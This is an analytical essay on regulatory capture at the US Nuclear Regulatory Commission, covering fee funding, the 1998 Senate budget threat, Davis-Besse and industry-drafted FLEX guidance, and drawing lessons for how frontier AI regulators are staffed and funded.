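# Staffing and Funding Frontier AI Regulators: Lessons from Industry and Political Influence at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

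## What regulatory capture is, how the NRC works, and which AI bodies are at issue

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that has licensed and inspected civilian nuclear reactors since 1975. Its budget comes mostly from fees on the companies it regulates. The president nominates its leaders and the Senate confirms them. Some critics say the NRC defers too much to the nuclear industry, while others say it burdens the industry with excessive delay and cost.

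That record interests people who work on artificial intelligence because governments are building bodies to oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These bodies, too, deal with a few firms that know their own technology far better than officials do. The risk is usually called regulatory capture, a lasting shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, brought about by that industry. People often apply the term to any regulator they think is too lenient, which makes it hard to tell whether a given agency has been captured or is only more lenient than they would like.

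### From Stigler's theory to a standard of proof

The modern argument about regulatory capture begins with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who claimed in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire their own regulation, and that it is designed and run mainly for their benefit. Unlike a company, the state can lawfully coerce, and Stigler listed four ways an industry might use that power: direct subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (or in favour of complementary ones), and legally enforced price-fixing. He thought firms would usually prefer entry control to subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that then share them. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. He acknowledged that some regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey,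 clearly hurts the regulated industry, but treated these cases as exceptions.

Stigler used truck regulation as his example. By the early 1930s every US state limited the size and weight of trucks, and the railways were losing freight to them. He reasoned that if the limits followed economic interests, states would allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where rail hauls were long (trucks competed poorly over greater distances) and where the roads were good. He ran a regression across the states and found all three relationships. The three factors together accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

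This is decent evidence that the rules matched the interests of farmers and railways, but much weaker evidence that either group brought the rules about. Stigler did think the railways' role was beyond dispute in two states, Texas and Louisiana. Both allowed trucks that served one railway station to carry 14,000 pounds, but limited trucks that served two or more stations, and so competed with the trains, to 7,000 pounds.

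Stigler's article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, it never uses that phrase. Its most famous line is overstated, even according to an admiring essay in ProMarket. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, still cites the line to support the view that laws written specially for AI will tend to favour the large technology companies they are meant to constrain.

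The most careful reply to Stigler is Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Stigler had told researchers to infer a regulation's true purpose from its actual effects. Carpenter and Moss argue that this makes capture far too easy to find because, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They also return to an 1892 letter that scholars have long quoted as proof that the Interstate Commerce Commission was captured. In it, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the commission alone, because the older it grew the more it would take the railways' view. The letter shows only that one observer with a stake in the matter expected the commission to be captured.

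Carpenter and Moss define capture as the result or process by which an industry, through its own "intent and action", consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. The shift may lie in the law or in its application. To establish it, an argument has to do three things:

1. State a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn.
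2. Show that policy moved away from that benchmark and towards the industry.
3. Show that the industry acted, and meant to act, in pursuit of the move, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Proving capture takes more than a motive or the fact that firms did well. Few cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think Stigler's own example, the airline board, comes closest in the United States, but even there they find the third element hard to prove. They admit that such a high standard may cause them to miss real cases, but they prefer that to finding capture where there is none, an error they consider much more common. That preference looks riskier for a safety regulator, because pressure on an inspector may leave little written evidence and a missed case can end in an accident.

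In a short account for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using statutes as the practical measure of the public interest, so that capture means policy that serves industry instead of what the legislature intended. This measure is harder to apply when the legislature changes the law. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress directed the NRC to facilitate the deployment of civilian nuclear technology while keeping its commitment to public health and safety. Faster licensing that could have looked like a concession to industry in 1990 might therefore count as following the law after 2024. The measure is also suspect if reactor companies obtained the law by lobbying, since, as Carpenter and Moss accept, an industry can capture a legislature as well as an agency.

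Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Weak capture reduces the public benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation at all. Strong capture does so much harm that the regulation or agency is no longer worth keeping as it stands. Stigler worried about rules that keep competitors out, but Carpenter and Moss think that the plausible cases of recent decades look more like "corrosive capture", in which firms get weaker rules or feebler enforcement. Corrosive capture is the more obvious worry for reactors and AI models, but Stigler's concern is also relevant because an expensive licence can burden existing firms while making it much harder for new ones to enter.

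### What capture is not

Three other things can produce a decision that pleases an industry.

Political control is influence over a regulator by a president, ministers or legislators, whether or not it serves the industry. In November 2026 the NRC narrowed the work of its outside safety advisers because a presidential order required it to.

In ordinary consultation, an agency asks for comments and sometimes changes its plans. For its October 2026 rule on licensing hearings, the NRC took public comment and then dropped a plan to bar non-lawyers from representing organisations, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reported. A reactor company that wins a point in the same way has not captured the agency.

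Reliance on industry information is the hardest thing to separate from capture. A company that wants to build a reactor supplies the safety case, and NRC staff check it. Another rule of October 2026 allows an applicant to support its case with test data from reactor demonstrations run by the energy and defence departments. Regulators cannot avoid this dependence where firms own the designs and the data. It becomes capture only if the firms deliberately and successfully use it to steer the regulator away from the public interest. Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to the subtler "cultural capture", in which officials come to share the industry's assumptions without noticing. One still has to show that the firms set out to produce that result and that it harmed the public.

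Four questions turn all this into something one can ask about a particular episode, in nuclear power or in AI.

1. Who gained? This includes asking whether the public gained too.
2. Through which channel? Money, drafting, jobs, appointments and technical information are the usual candidates.
3. What changed, measured against a stated benchmark, and did the change last?
4. What evidence shows that the industry caused it? A document or testimony counts for more than timing, and timing for more than motive.

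If it is clear who gained and through what channel, but the fourth question is unanswered, capture is only a suspicion. Most public accusations of capture leave that question unanswered.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946, built nuclear weapons. After a 1954 law opened civilian nuclear power to private companies, the commission also promoted the industry and regulated its safety. To separate promotion from regulation, Congress dissolved the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC, whose first members took office in January 1975.

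Five commissioners run the NRC. They serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The president picks one of them as chairman, who is the agency's spokesman and principal executive officer. The law requires no particular qualifications. Geiger (2026), in *The transformation of the NRC*, found that 74 per cent of the 42 people who had served as commissioners had a technical education. Three commissioners make a quorum, and the NRC had exactly three for part of 2025.

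Career staff do nearly all of the NRC's work. They review applications, draft rules and inspect plants, and some are resident inspectors permanently posted at a plant. The NRC had roughly 2,800 staff at the start of 2025, and more than 500 left that year, according to Commissioner Bradley Crowell's testimony to Congress. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of outside experts, separately advises the commissioners on safety.

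The NRC's power comes from the licence that anyone needs to build or run a commercial power reactor. The agency can attach conditions to the licence, inspect for compliance with them, fine the company that holds it (the licensee), and suspend or revoke it, which shuts the plant.

### Two complaints about one agency

Comments on the NRC's October 2026 rule, which lets reactor applicants reuse DOE and DOD test data, included both of the standing complaints about the agency. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor start-ups Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, called the traditional licensing routes slow and expensive, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* (2026). Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, feared the rule would let reactors avoid independent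 civilian review. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and it added a subsection stating that safety standards had not changed.

Both sides can cite facts. The NRC says that contested licensing hearings often took years, and its new schedule allows 18 months for the most complicated cases and about six for the simplest. But Crowell told senators in May 2026 that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced, and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". Guerra and Khlaaf argue in a report for the AI Now Institute that AI companies in need of electricity have put unprecedented pressure on regulators to loosen long-standing radiation standards, and that a May 2025 presidential order on NRC reform has reduced the agency's independence. If they are right about the pressure, some of it comes from the licensees' would-be customers, and a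 search for capture by reactor companies alone would miss it.

In December 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, President Carter replaced Joseph Hendrie as NRC chairman. President Reagan made Hendrie chairman again in March 1981, which observers saw as a reaction to slow licensing under Hendrie's successor. Neither change shows capture, because the law lets the president choose the chairman.

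Both complaints can also be true at once. Different parts of the NRC deal with new designs and existing plants, so the agency could be too slow in reviewing a start-up's design and too lenient in overseeing a forty-year-old plant. Slowness could even result from capture, if established companies wanted the delay to keep out rivals. Stigler's theory allows for this, but showing it would require evidence that those companies had worked for the delay.

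The November 2026 change to the advisory committee shows how the four questions sort such cases. Companies seeking to renew a licence are likely to gain, because the commission no longer has to refer renewals to the committee. The channel was the presidential order, which told the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee also loses its three-yearly reviews of the NRC's safety research and its right to recommend a new rule and get a reply within 90 days. The rule was due to take effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrived first. The NRC gives the president's order as its reason, which establishes political control. Calling the change capture would also require showing that the industry had obtained the order, or at least the part about the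 committee, and the text of the rule doesn't show whether it did.

### The AI bodies

None of the AI bodies has anything like the NRC's licence. Several have no legal powers over developers, and some exist only as proposals.

- The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), known as the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models for the British government. It cannot block a release or fine a company.
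- Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is a unit of the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. It too lacks the power to fine. The initials stand for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI; before 2026 it was CAISI. The administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
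- The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It has legal powers behind it: the Commission can demand information from developers and fine them.
- The attorneys general of California and New York can go to court for penalties under their states' laws on frontier models, New York's from January 2027.
- The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, had 120 days to recommend a federal response. It advises, and the safety commitments that AI companies have made to the White House are voluntary, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* (2026) notes.
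- A proposed US watchdog would copy FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. It has no powers because nobody has created it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) argued days later that design choices made at that stage would decide whether it worked.

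## Who pays the NRC: fee funding and the 1998 Senate budget threat

Nuclear companies pay for most of their own regulation, which is the most obvious reason to suspect they have some influence over the regulator. Congress gave the NRC $971.5 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the agency planned to collect $818.8 million from licensees and applicants, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

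### How the industry came to pay

A 1952 law lets federal agencies charge identifiable customers for specific services, such as reviewing an application. Annual fees, which a licensed reactor owes whether or not it requests a service, began in the 1987 fiscal year. Congress then quickly raised the share of the budget that the NRC had to recover through fees.

| Fiscal years | Share the NRC had to recover | Source of the requirement |
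|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 33% | Budget act of 1985 |
| 1988–1989 | At least 45% | Budget act of 1987 |
| 1991–2000 | About 100%, less some excluded amounts | Budget act of 1990, later extended |
| 2001–2005 | Two points less each year, down to 90% | Appropriations act for 2001 |
| 2006–2020 | 90% | Later extensions |
| 2021 onwards | About 100%, less excluded activities | Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 |

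The reduction to 90 per cent followed a long argument about fairness. Congress told the NRC in 1992 to review its annual fees, and the agency received 566 comments. Only 26 came from reactor licensees, while 405 were form letters supporting Troxler, a company that opposed higher fees for users of industrial gauges. An NRC staff paper of December 1993, filed together with Hoyle (1994), *Request for Seed Money for State Seeking 274b Agreement*, accepted one of the main complaints. The NRC had no licensee to bill for some of its work, such as helping foreign regulators or overseeing the states that license radioactive materials themselves, so it spread the cost over companies that got nothing from it. In 1993 this came to $21.4 million, of which power reactors paid $18.2 million. The staff proposed several changes, mostly to take costs like these out of the fees, which would have lowered recovery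 to about 90 per cent, the figure Congress adopted seven years later.

In the 2019 act Congress replaced the flat 90 per cent recovery requirement with a list of excluded activities that taxpayers fund. The old provision ended in October 2020, according to the U.S. Code. The list includes much of what the staff wanted to remove in 1993, along with homeland security work and preparation for advanced reactors. The exclusions came to $152.6 million in 2026, so the nominal 100 per cent recovery covered about 84 per cent of the budget.

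### How the NRC sets the fees

Each year, Congress sets the NRC's appropriation, the sum the agency may spend that year. The NRC then works out which fees will bring in the required amount, publishes a draft for comment and issues a final rule. According to the NRC's public answers about fees, it runs on the appropriation and passes the fees to the Treasury rather than spending them. In 2026 the president signed the appropriation on 23 January and the NRC published its final fees on 16 June, so companies learned their exact bill more than eight months into the fiscal year.

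The NRC charges two kinds of fee. Service fees pay for work on a particular company's behalf, mostly by the hour. To set the 2026 hourly rate, the NRC added the salaries and benefits of staff who work directly on its programmes ($361.3 million), the support those programmes need ($115.3 million) and the agency's general costs, such as rent and computing ($312.3 million). It then divided the total by the hours that the direct staff were likely to spend on such work, about 2.34 million. The resulting rate is $337 an hour, less than half of which covers the direct staff's salaries and benefits.

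Annual fees recover the costs that service fees do not cover, including most research and rule-writing. For 2026 the NRC put the cost of regulating power reactors at $682.4 million and expected service fees to cover $158.6 million of it. After small adjustments, $527.6 million remained to divide equally among 95 reactors, or $5,554,000 each. Every operating reactor also pays $325,000 towards the regulation of spent fuel and decommissioning, which brings its total annual fee to $5,879,000.

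If the owner of a single reactor asks for a licence change that takes 10,000 staff hours to review, the review costs $3.37 million at $337 an hour, plus any outside contractors. The owner's total NRC fees for the year are then about $9.2 million. A company applying to build an advanced reactor would pay $1.54 million for the same hours, because its rate under the ADVANCE Act of 2024 is $154 an hour, which covers only the salaries and benefits of reactor-safety staff.

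If ten of the 95 reactors closed and the shared cost stayed at $527.6 million, owners of the remaining 85 would owe about $6.21 million per reactor, an increase of nearly 12 per cent. The increase could be smaller because the NRC would have fewer plants to inspect, or larger because it would also lose most of the service fees from the ten closed reactors. Owners who keep their reactors running therefore have a financial interest in whether other reactors close.

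Congress limited these increases in the 2019 act, which says a reactor's annual fee should not exceed the 2015 fee adjusted for inflation, "to the maximum extent practicable", according to FindLaw's copy of the text. The limit was $6,537,000 in 2026, so the fee after ten closures would still be within it. Again assuming a fixed shared cost, it would take 15 closures to push the fee over the limit. The NRC would then have to cut its costs, find the money elsewhere or waive the cap for a year. A waiver would be awkward because Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the commission would have to tell the relevant congressional committees in writing that the cap may compromise its safety and security mission. PocketLaw's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission user fees and annual charges for fiscal year 2021* sets out this condition.

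### The Senate threat of June 1998

On 3 June 1998 the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, publicly attacked a budget plan that the Senate Appropriations Committee was due to consider the next day. According to the NRC's *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1998), the plan would have removed more than 700 of the agency's 2,934 staff, including over 500 who worked on the oversight of nuclear plants. Jackson put the loss at nearly 40 per cent of the people responsible for reactor safety. She said every commissioner believed that the full cut would limit the NRC's ability to protect the public. The commission had learned of the plan the day before a meeting about the Millstone plant in Connecticut, whose reactors had been a major problem for the agency for several years.

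The draft Senate report supported the cut by comparing the NRC with regulators in France and Japan. Jackson replied that the French industry consisted of one national utility with three standard designs, while more than 40 American utilities ran about 80 different designs. She also noted that France had no resident inspectors.

Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, who chaired the subcommittee that wrote the NRC's budget, was behind the plan. Mother Jones' *Senator Strangelove* (1999) reported that he thought the agency's rules too stringent and had threatened to cut $90 million. In his 2004 book *A Brighter Tomorrow*, Domenici himself described warning Jackson that he would cut the budget by a third unless the NRC dropped its adversarial attitude to the industry. Critics often give a larger number. San Onofre Safety's *Congress told NRC stop enforcing regulations or we'll cut your budget*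 (2012) quotes David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who spent years at the Union of Concerned Scientists, describing a 40 per cent budget cut. The 40 per cent figure probably comes from Jackson's statement, where it refers to reactor-safety staff. A $90 million cut would have been about a fifth of the budget.

The cut never happened, but the agency changed course anyway. According to an NRC letter from that summer, the Senate bill provided $470.8 million and the House bill $467.5 million, close to the previous year's budget. In July the commissioners held a public round table with some of their harshest critics, and on 30 July they told senators that the criticism had been a "useful impetus" for such discussions (NRC, 1998). A year later the NRC (1999) reported to Congress on regulatory reform and on streamlining its organisation. Budgeted staff fell to roughly 2,800 by 2000, a far smaller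 loss than Jackson had warned of.

Enforcement and inspection changed more than staffing did. From 1999 the NRC stopped issuing formal notices for most of the least severe violations, provided the plant recorded the problem in its own repair system. In April 2000 it replaced periodic report cards and a "watch list" of troubled sites with the Reactor Oversight Process, which covered all plants. Plants report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and NRC inspectors carry out a basic set of inspections at every plant. The agency grades the indicators and inspection findings by their importance to safety, from green through white and yellow to red. A plant with all green results gets only the basic inspections, and worse colours bring more inspection and eventually orders to act. Supporters thought this would move inspectors' time from paperwork to real hazards. Critics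 disliked the reliance on numbers supplied by the plants themselves.

Licensees clearly gained, since they received fewer citations and the better performers faced less inspection. It is harder to show that the industry caused the change. Jackson remarked that many of the points in the Senate report were longstanding industry complaints. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-918* lists both her and Joe Colvin, head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, as witnesses. In the Institute's undated press release *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus*, Colvin urged Congress to authorise the NRC's budget one year at a time until it was satisfied with the agency's reforms. The industry therefore openly asked Congress to use the budget as pressure, though that isn't the same as asking for 700 job cuts. Domenici also had his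 own plans for nuclear power. His aide Steve Bell told Mother Jones that the senator wanted to rekindle a national debate about it.

Some of the reform was also under way before June 1998. In her statement, Jackson mentioned the commission's wish to make its rules more "risk-informed" and argued that the cut would slow this down. The threat may have sped up changes that the NRC already favoured and tilted them towards less enforcement. At Richard Meserve's first oversight hearing as NRC chairman, Senator James Inhofe listed enforcement reforms and a more risk-based approach among the changes since July 1998, according to the U.S. Senate transcript. Domenici's own account is good evidence of political control in a direction the industry liked, while capture by the industry remains a reasonable suspicion.

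### Davis-Besse

The most serious test of the new arrangements came at Davis-Besse, a single-reactor plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. Engineers at other plants had found cracks in the nozzles through which control rods pass into the reactor vessel, and in August 2001 the NRC asked the plants at greatest risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner, wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown the following spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but in November the agency's managers accepted a compromise and let it run until 16 February 2002. In March workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the vessel's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding in the coolant. A rupture would have drained cooling water from the reactor.

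The NRC's Inspector General, the agency's internal investigator, reported in December 2002 that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. He also found that the NRC seemed to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant, when it should have asked whether it still had reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. Meserve rejected the criticism as unfair to staff, who in his view had judged the extra weeks of operation to be safe.

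The best evidence that the events of 1998 contributed concerns inspectors. The NRC's own review group reported in 2002 that some posts covering the plant had been vacant for long periods in the late 1990s, when the warning signs were building up. But FirstEnergy's analysis put the start of the leak in the mid-1990s, before Domenici's threat. The company had also misled the NRC about how well it had inspected the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. More inspectors might still have caught the problem. A lack of staff doesn't explain the November decision, because the managers who made it already had a draft shutdown order. If 1998 influenced them, it was by making them more reluctant to impose costs on a plant without proof. The Inspector General's findings are consistent with that but do not trace the reluctance back to the Senate.

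The case alone does not show capture either. FirstEnergy gained nearly seven weeks of operation through persuasion and false information, but this was one decision, and Carpenter and Moss require a repeated pattern. The NRC had rated the plant green until the hole was discovered, which should worry supporters of the Reactor Oversight Process.

### Do the fee payers control the NRC?

Licensees have little direct control over the fees. A licensee can't withhold its fee or reward a friendly office with a larger one, because Congress sets the total and the Treasury gets the money. In the early 1990s the American Mining Congress, a trade association, suggested giving licensees some control over their fees, for example through a review board, according to the staff paper filed with Hoyle. The present system has no such board. Companies can comment on the draft fees, but this has little effect.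 In 2026 several asked the NRC to use unspent money from earlier years to lower the annual fees, and it replied that only Congress could direct this.

The indirect effect of fee funding is more troubling. In 1998 the NRC was recovering about 100 per cent of its budget from licensees, so nearly all the savings from a $90 million cut would have gone to them rather than to taxpayers. Congress can threaten a tax-funded agency in the same way, so the fees didn't create Domenici's power, but they gave a small, well-organised group a financial interest in his using it. The public, which benefits from inspection, had no comparable group to defend the budget. The opposite argument is that an agency that costs the Treasury little is easy to fund generously. Both effects are probably real, and which is stronger may depend on who chairs the subcommittee. Industry levies proposed for AI regulators would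 raise the same problem if politicians set the total each year.

The dominant fee payers don't seem to be behind the recent discounts either. Stigler expected established firms to use regulation to keep rivals out, yet the reduced hourly rate makes entry cheaper for companies with new designs. In 2026 one commenter urged the NRC to make sure that existing licensees would not pay for the discount. The NRC replied that Congress had already excluded the uncharged overhead from fee recovery, so taxpayers cover it. Influence could still have come through Congress, because supporters of new reactors had been asking for fee relief for years.

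### Does hourly billing make it slow?

Applicants have long complained that every question from NRC staff adds to their bill and that the agency has no reason to hurry. The NRC reports fees of $45 million to $70 million for the two most recently certified reactor designs.

The NRC doesn't make money by dragging out reviews, as the crude version of the complaint claims. Each extra $1 million in service fees reduces the amount it must collect in annual fees by $1 million, and its budget stays the same. A better version of the complaint is that the applicant pays for delay and the NRC doesn't. The NRC gains nothing from finishing early, because the cost of the staff it frees stays in the budget and moves into the annual fees. Something like this happened in 2026. The NRC expected $15.5 million less in service fees from the power-reactor group, partly because staff had learned to review licence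 renewals in fewer hours, and this helped push the annual fee up from $5,319,000 to $5,554,000. But the example also counts against the complaint, since the NRC made renewals quicker while it was still billing by the hour.

Fees may do more harm to technology that has no licensees yet. Someone has to write the rules and train the reviewers before the first application arrives, and with fee recovery that can mean charging today's plants for work that helps their future competitors. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), an advocacy group for new reactors, argued that this groundwork deserved public money, as roads and bridges do. It also wanted the NRC to look for ways to defer fees for new applicants. Congress has since provided some public money. In 2026 taxpayers paid $19.2 million for the NRC's groundwork on advanced reactors and $19.4 million for the overhead that the reduced rate leaves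 out, together about 4 per cent of the budget. The reduced rate halves the price of a review but doesn't shorten it, so it doesn't show whether billing causes delay.

A newer measure, fixed limits on service fees, targets delay directly. President Trump's May 2025 order on NRC reform called for the limits, which took effect on 1 October 2026. An applicant for a combined licence, which covers both building and running a reactor, now pays at most $30,145,000 if it has no earlier approvals to rely on, or $14,590,000 at the advanced-reactor rate. Renewing a reactor licence costs at most $5,418,000. The NRC must set a lower limit for a simpler application where it can, and it may raise the limit only if the applicant causes the extra work. Otherwise neither the applicant nor other licensees pay for an overrun, so presumably taxpayers do.

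Some commenters warned that staff would become reluctant to work on anything likely to exceed its limit, and that applicants might delay. The NRC disagreed, saying it expects the limits to make staff look for the important safety issues early, and it has promised to continue any review that runs over. Under hourly billing without limits, a reviewer with a doubt could keep asking questions at the applicant's expense. The limits give the agency a reason to stop asking. Much depends on whether managers let reviewers continue past the limit, and the limits are too new for anyone to know whether they will.

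## Safety guidance written by the nuclear industry and endorsed by the NRC

NRC rules often state a result, such as keeping a reactor's fuel cool after an extreme flood, and leave the method to the licensee. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), works out much of the detail of what a plant must buy, build and practise, and what an NRC reviewer should accept as proof. NEI writes this up as a guide, which the NRC endorses as one way to meet the rule.

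### From industry draft to NRC guidance

After the NRC issues a rule or an order, NEI brings together people from the industry to draft a guide, which it submits for endorsement. NRC staff comment on the draft and meet NEI to discuss it, and NEI revises it. The staff then write a much shorter document accepting the guide and listing any clarifications and exceptions (points on which they will not accept NEI's text). They publish this document in draft for public comment, and often take it to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, before issuing the final version.

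The NRC and NEI can work closely together on guidance. In February 2013, Diec (2013), in *NEI 06-06 rev 6 public meeting*, sent NEI a marked-up copy of a guide to fitness-for-duty checks, such as drug testing, at reactor construction sites. Writing on behalf of the NRC staff, Diec also proposed a day-long public session on the staff's comments. In April, Kline (2013), in *NEI 06-06*, replied for NEI with a version that included "all of the changes that have been agreed to". Other reviews are slow. NEI submitted a guide on changes to spent-fuel storage in September 2012, and the NRC's *Final Response to the September 10, 2012, NEI Submittal* (2015) came more than two and a half years later.

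Outsiders can attend most of these meetings, but they don't always say much. According to the NRC's record of a May 2012 meeting on an NEI fire-safety guide, members of the public asked no questions. Following successive drafts of a technical document takes time, and few people outside the industry are paid to do it.

### Why an optional method becomes the usual one

Companies do not have to follow industry guidance that the NRC endorses. When the NRC endorsed NEI's guide to backup equipment in 2012, it announced in *Japan Lessons-Learned Project Directorate Interim Staff Guidance JLD-ISG-2012-01* (2012) that following the guide was not required. A company could use another method if it gave the staff enough information to verify it. But in the guidance itself, *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2012), the NRC told companies that its staff would judge their plans by the endorsed method unless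 they proposed an acceptable alternative.

A plant owner who follows the guide knows in advance that the NRC accepts the approach. An owner who prefers another method must pay engineers to devise it and may then have to pay for the NRC's review, with no assurance of approval. At the 2026 hourly rate, 2,000 extra hours of review would cost $674,000. The White House budget office classed the 2012 guidance as a "major rule", a category for measures with large economic effects, which suggests the office expected companies to follow it.

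The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 also directs federal agencies to adopt technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The NRC does this with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' codes for pressure vessels and pipes, which it has made binding by citing them in its rules. NEI's guides fit the act less well. The White House's instructions for applying the act describe a consensus body as open to interested parties, balanced between them and equipped with an appeals process. An industry task force wrote NEI's 2012 guide, and an industry steering committee oversaw the work. The act helps explain why agencies are comfortable with outside drafts, but it doesn't oblige the NRC to accept one from a trade association.

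The NRC's backfit rule makes the first endorsed version of a guidance document especially important. The rule requires the agency to justify most new demands on existing plants, usually with a cost-benefit analysis. Staff who object to a draft need only explain why, but if they accept a weak method and later change their minds, they may have to show that the improvement is worth its cost.

### The 2012 order on backup equipment

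In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the fuel in three reactors melted. An NRC task force recommended that American plants protect the portable emergency equipment they had bought after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that sites with several reactors have enough for all of them. In December 2011 NEI proposed a broader scheme that would rely mainly on portable pumps and generators, called FLEX, short for diverse and flexible coping strategies. The NRC later acknowledged that "stakeholder input" had led its staff towards a more performance-based approach, which specifies the required result instead of the equipment.

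The NRC issued order EA-12-049 on 12 March 2012. It required each plant to be able to cool its reactor cores and spent fuel, and protect the containment buildings around its reactors, after an extreme event that cut off all alternating-current (AC) power and normal access to cooling water at every reactor on the site. Plants would first use installed equipment, then portable equipment kept on site, and then enough equipment from elsewhere to continue indefinitely.

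The NRC staff had to publish guidance by the end of August. In their slides for a meeting on 28 March, *Order EA-12-049 Mitigation Strategies ISG Development* (2012), they listed the subjects that NEI's guide should cover. They also warned that there would be no time for repeated submissions, but NEI submitted five versions.

| Date in 2012 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 May | NEI submits its first version, Revision B |
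| 13 May | NEI submits Revision B1 after a public meeting |
| 31 May | NRC staff publish draft guidance endorsing B1, with exceptions |
| 20 June | Members of the NRC's advisory committee question the staff |
| 3 July | NEI submits Revision C, accepting many of the exceptions |
| 3 August | NEI submits a draft of Revision 0, accepting many of the rest |
| 21 August | NEI submits the final Revision 0, with editorial corrections |
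| 29 August | The NRC endorses Revision 0, with clarifications |

In the B1 draft of its *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2012), NEI advised plants to plan for a loss of AC power but assume that their batteries would still work. Plants could also assume that the distribution system (the switchgear and cabinets that route electricity around a plant) would still work, as long as they protected it to their existing design standard. These assumptions matter because batteries give operators time, and a portable generator is much harder to use if the switchgear it should plug into has collapsed. Yet in the draft's introduction, NEI noted that the tsunami had flooded Fukushima's distribution system.

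Members of the advisory committee challenged these assumptions on 20 June, according to the NRC's transcript. John Stetkar said that switchgear and control cabinets were typically the first equipment predicted to fail in studies of severe earthquakes. Dennis Bley asked why planning didn't begin with the worst case, since operators facing a milder one would have time to adjust. Eric Bowman of the NRC staff replied that NEI's assumptions were only a baseline. The guide also provided for connecting generators directly to equipment and for starting steam-driven pumps by hand. Bowman thought that going straight to "end-of-the-world scenarios" might lose the benefit of a graduated response.

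Stetkar also questioned NEI's rule on spare equipment, which called for one more set than a site had reactors. A two-reactor site would need three sets, but NEI would also accept two large pumps, each able to supply both reactors. If two pumps failed, a site with three small pumps would have one reactor short of water, while a site with two large pumps would have both short. Bowman called this a fair comment and promised to look into it.

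Project manager Steve Bloom recalled at the meeting that the staff had taken 13 or 15 exceptions to NEI's draft. One required plants to consider the flood risk that the NRC had accepted for neighbouring sites. Another made licensees responsible for overseeing the off-site depots, which let the NRC take enforcement action if a depot neglected its equipment. The staff also rejected a new maintenance and testing programme in favour of methods they already accepted. NEI incorporated most of the exceptions into its text, so the final guidance contained only a few clarifications. One was that plants should keep their estimates of how long they could cope on installed equipment up to date. The NRC accepted NEI's method for setting the baseline and did not require plants to assume that the distribution system had failed.

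Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wanted plants to prepare for conditions at least as severe as those at Fukushima, including an immediate loss of direct-current power from the batteries. Lyman (2012), in *Comments on the Draft Interim Staff Guidance for Compliance with Order EA-12-049*, also objected to commercial-grade equipment, which he said might not survive even the events a plant was built to withstand, and to letting a set of equipment stay out of service for up to 90 days. He wanted plants to last at least 24 hours on installed equipment and seven days on portable equipment. He complained that NEI's guide covered only how to prevent core damage, not what would follow if prevention failed. In the final guidance, the NRC referred operators in that situation to its existing advice on severe accidents. Lyman credited the staff with refusing to exempt a new reactor design,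 the AP1000, from some of the equipment requirements.

He suspected that companies had begun buying FLEX equipment before any requirements existed because they wanted to create "facts on the ground". He thought the reported cost of $1 million to $2 million per plant was a bargain compared with the safety upgrades France was making.

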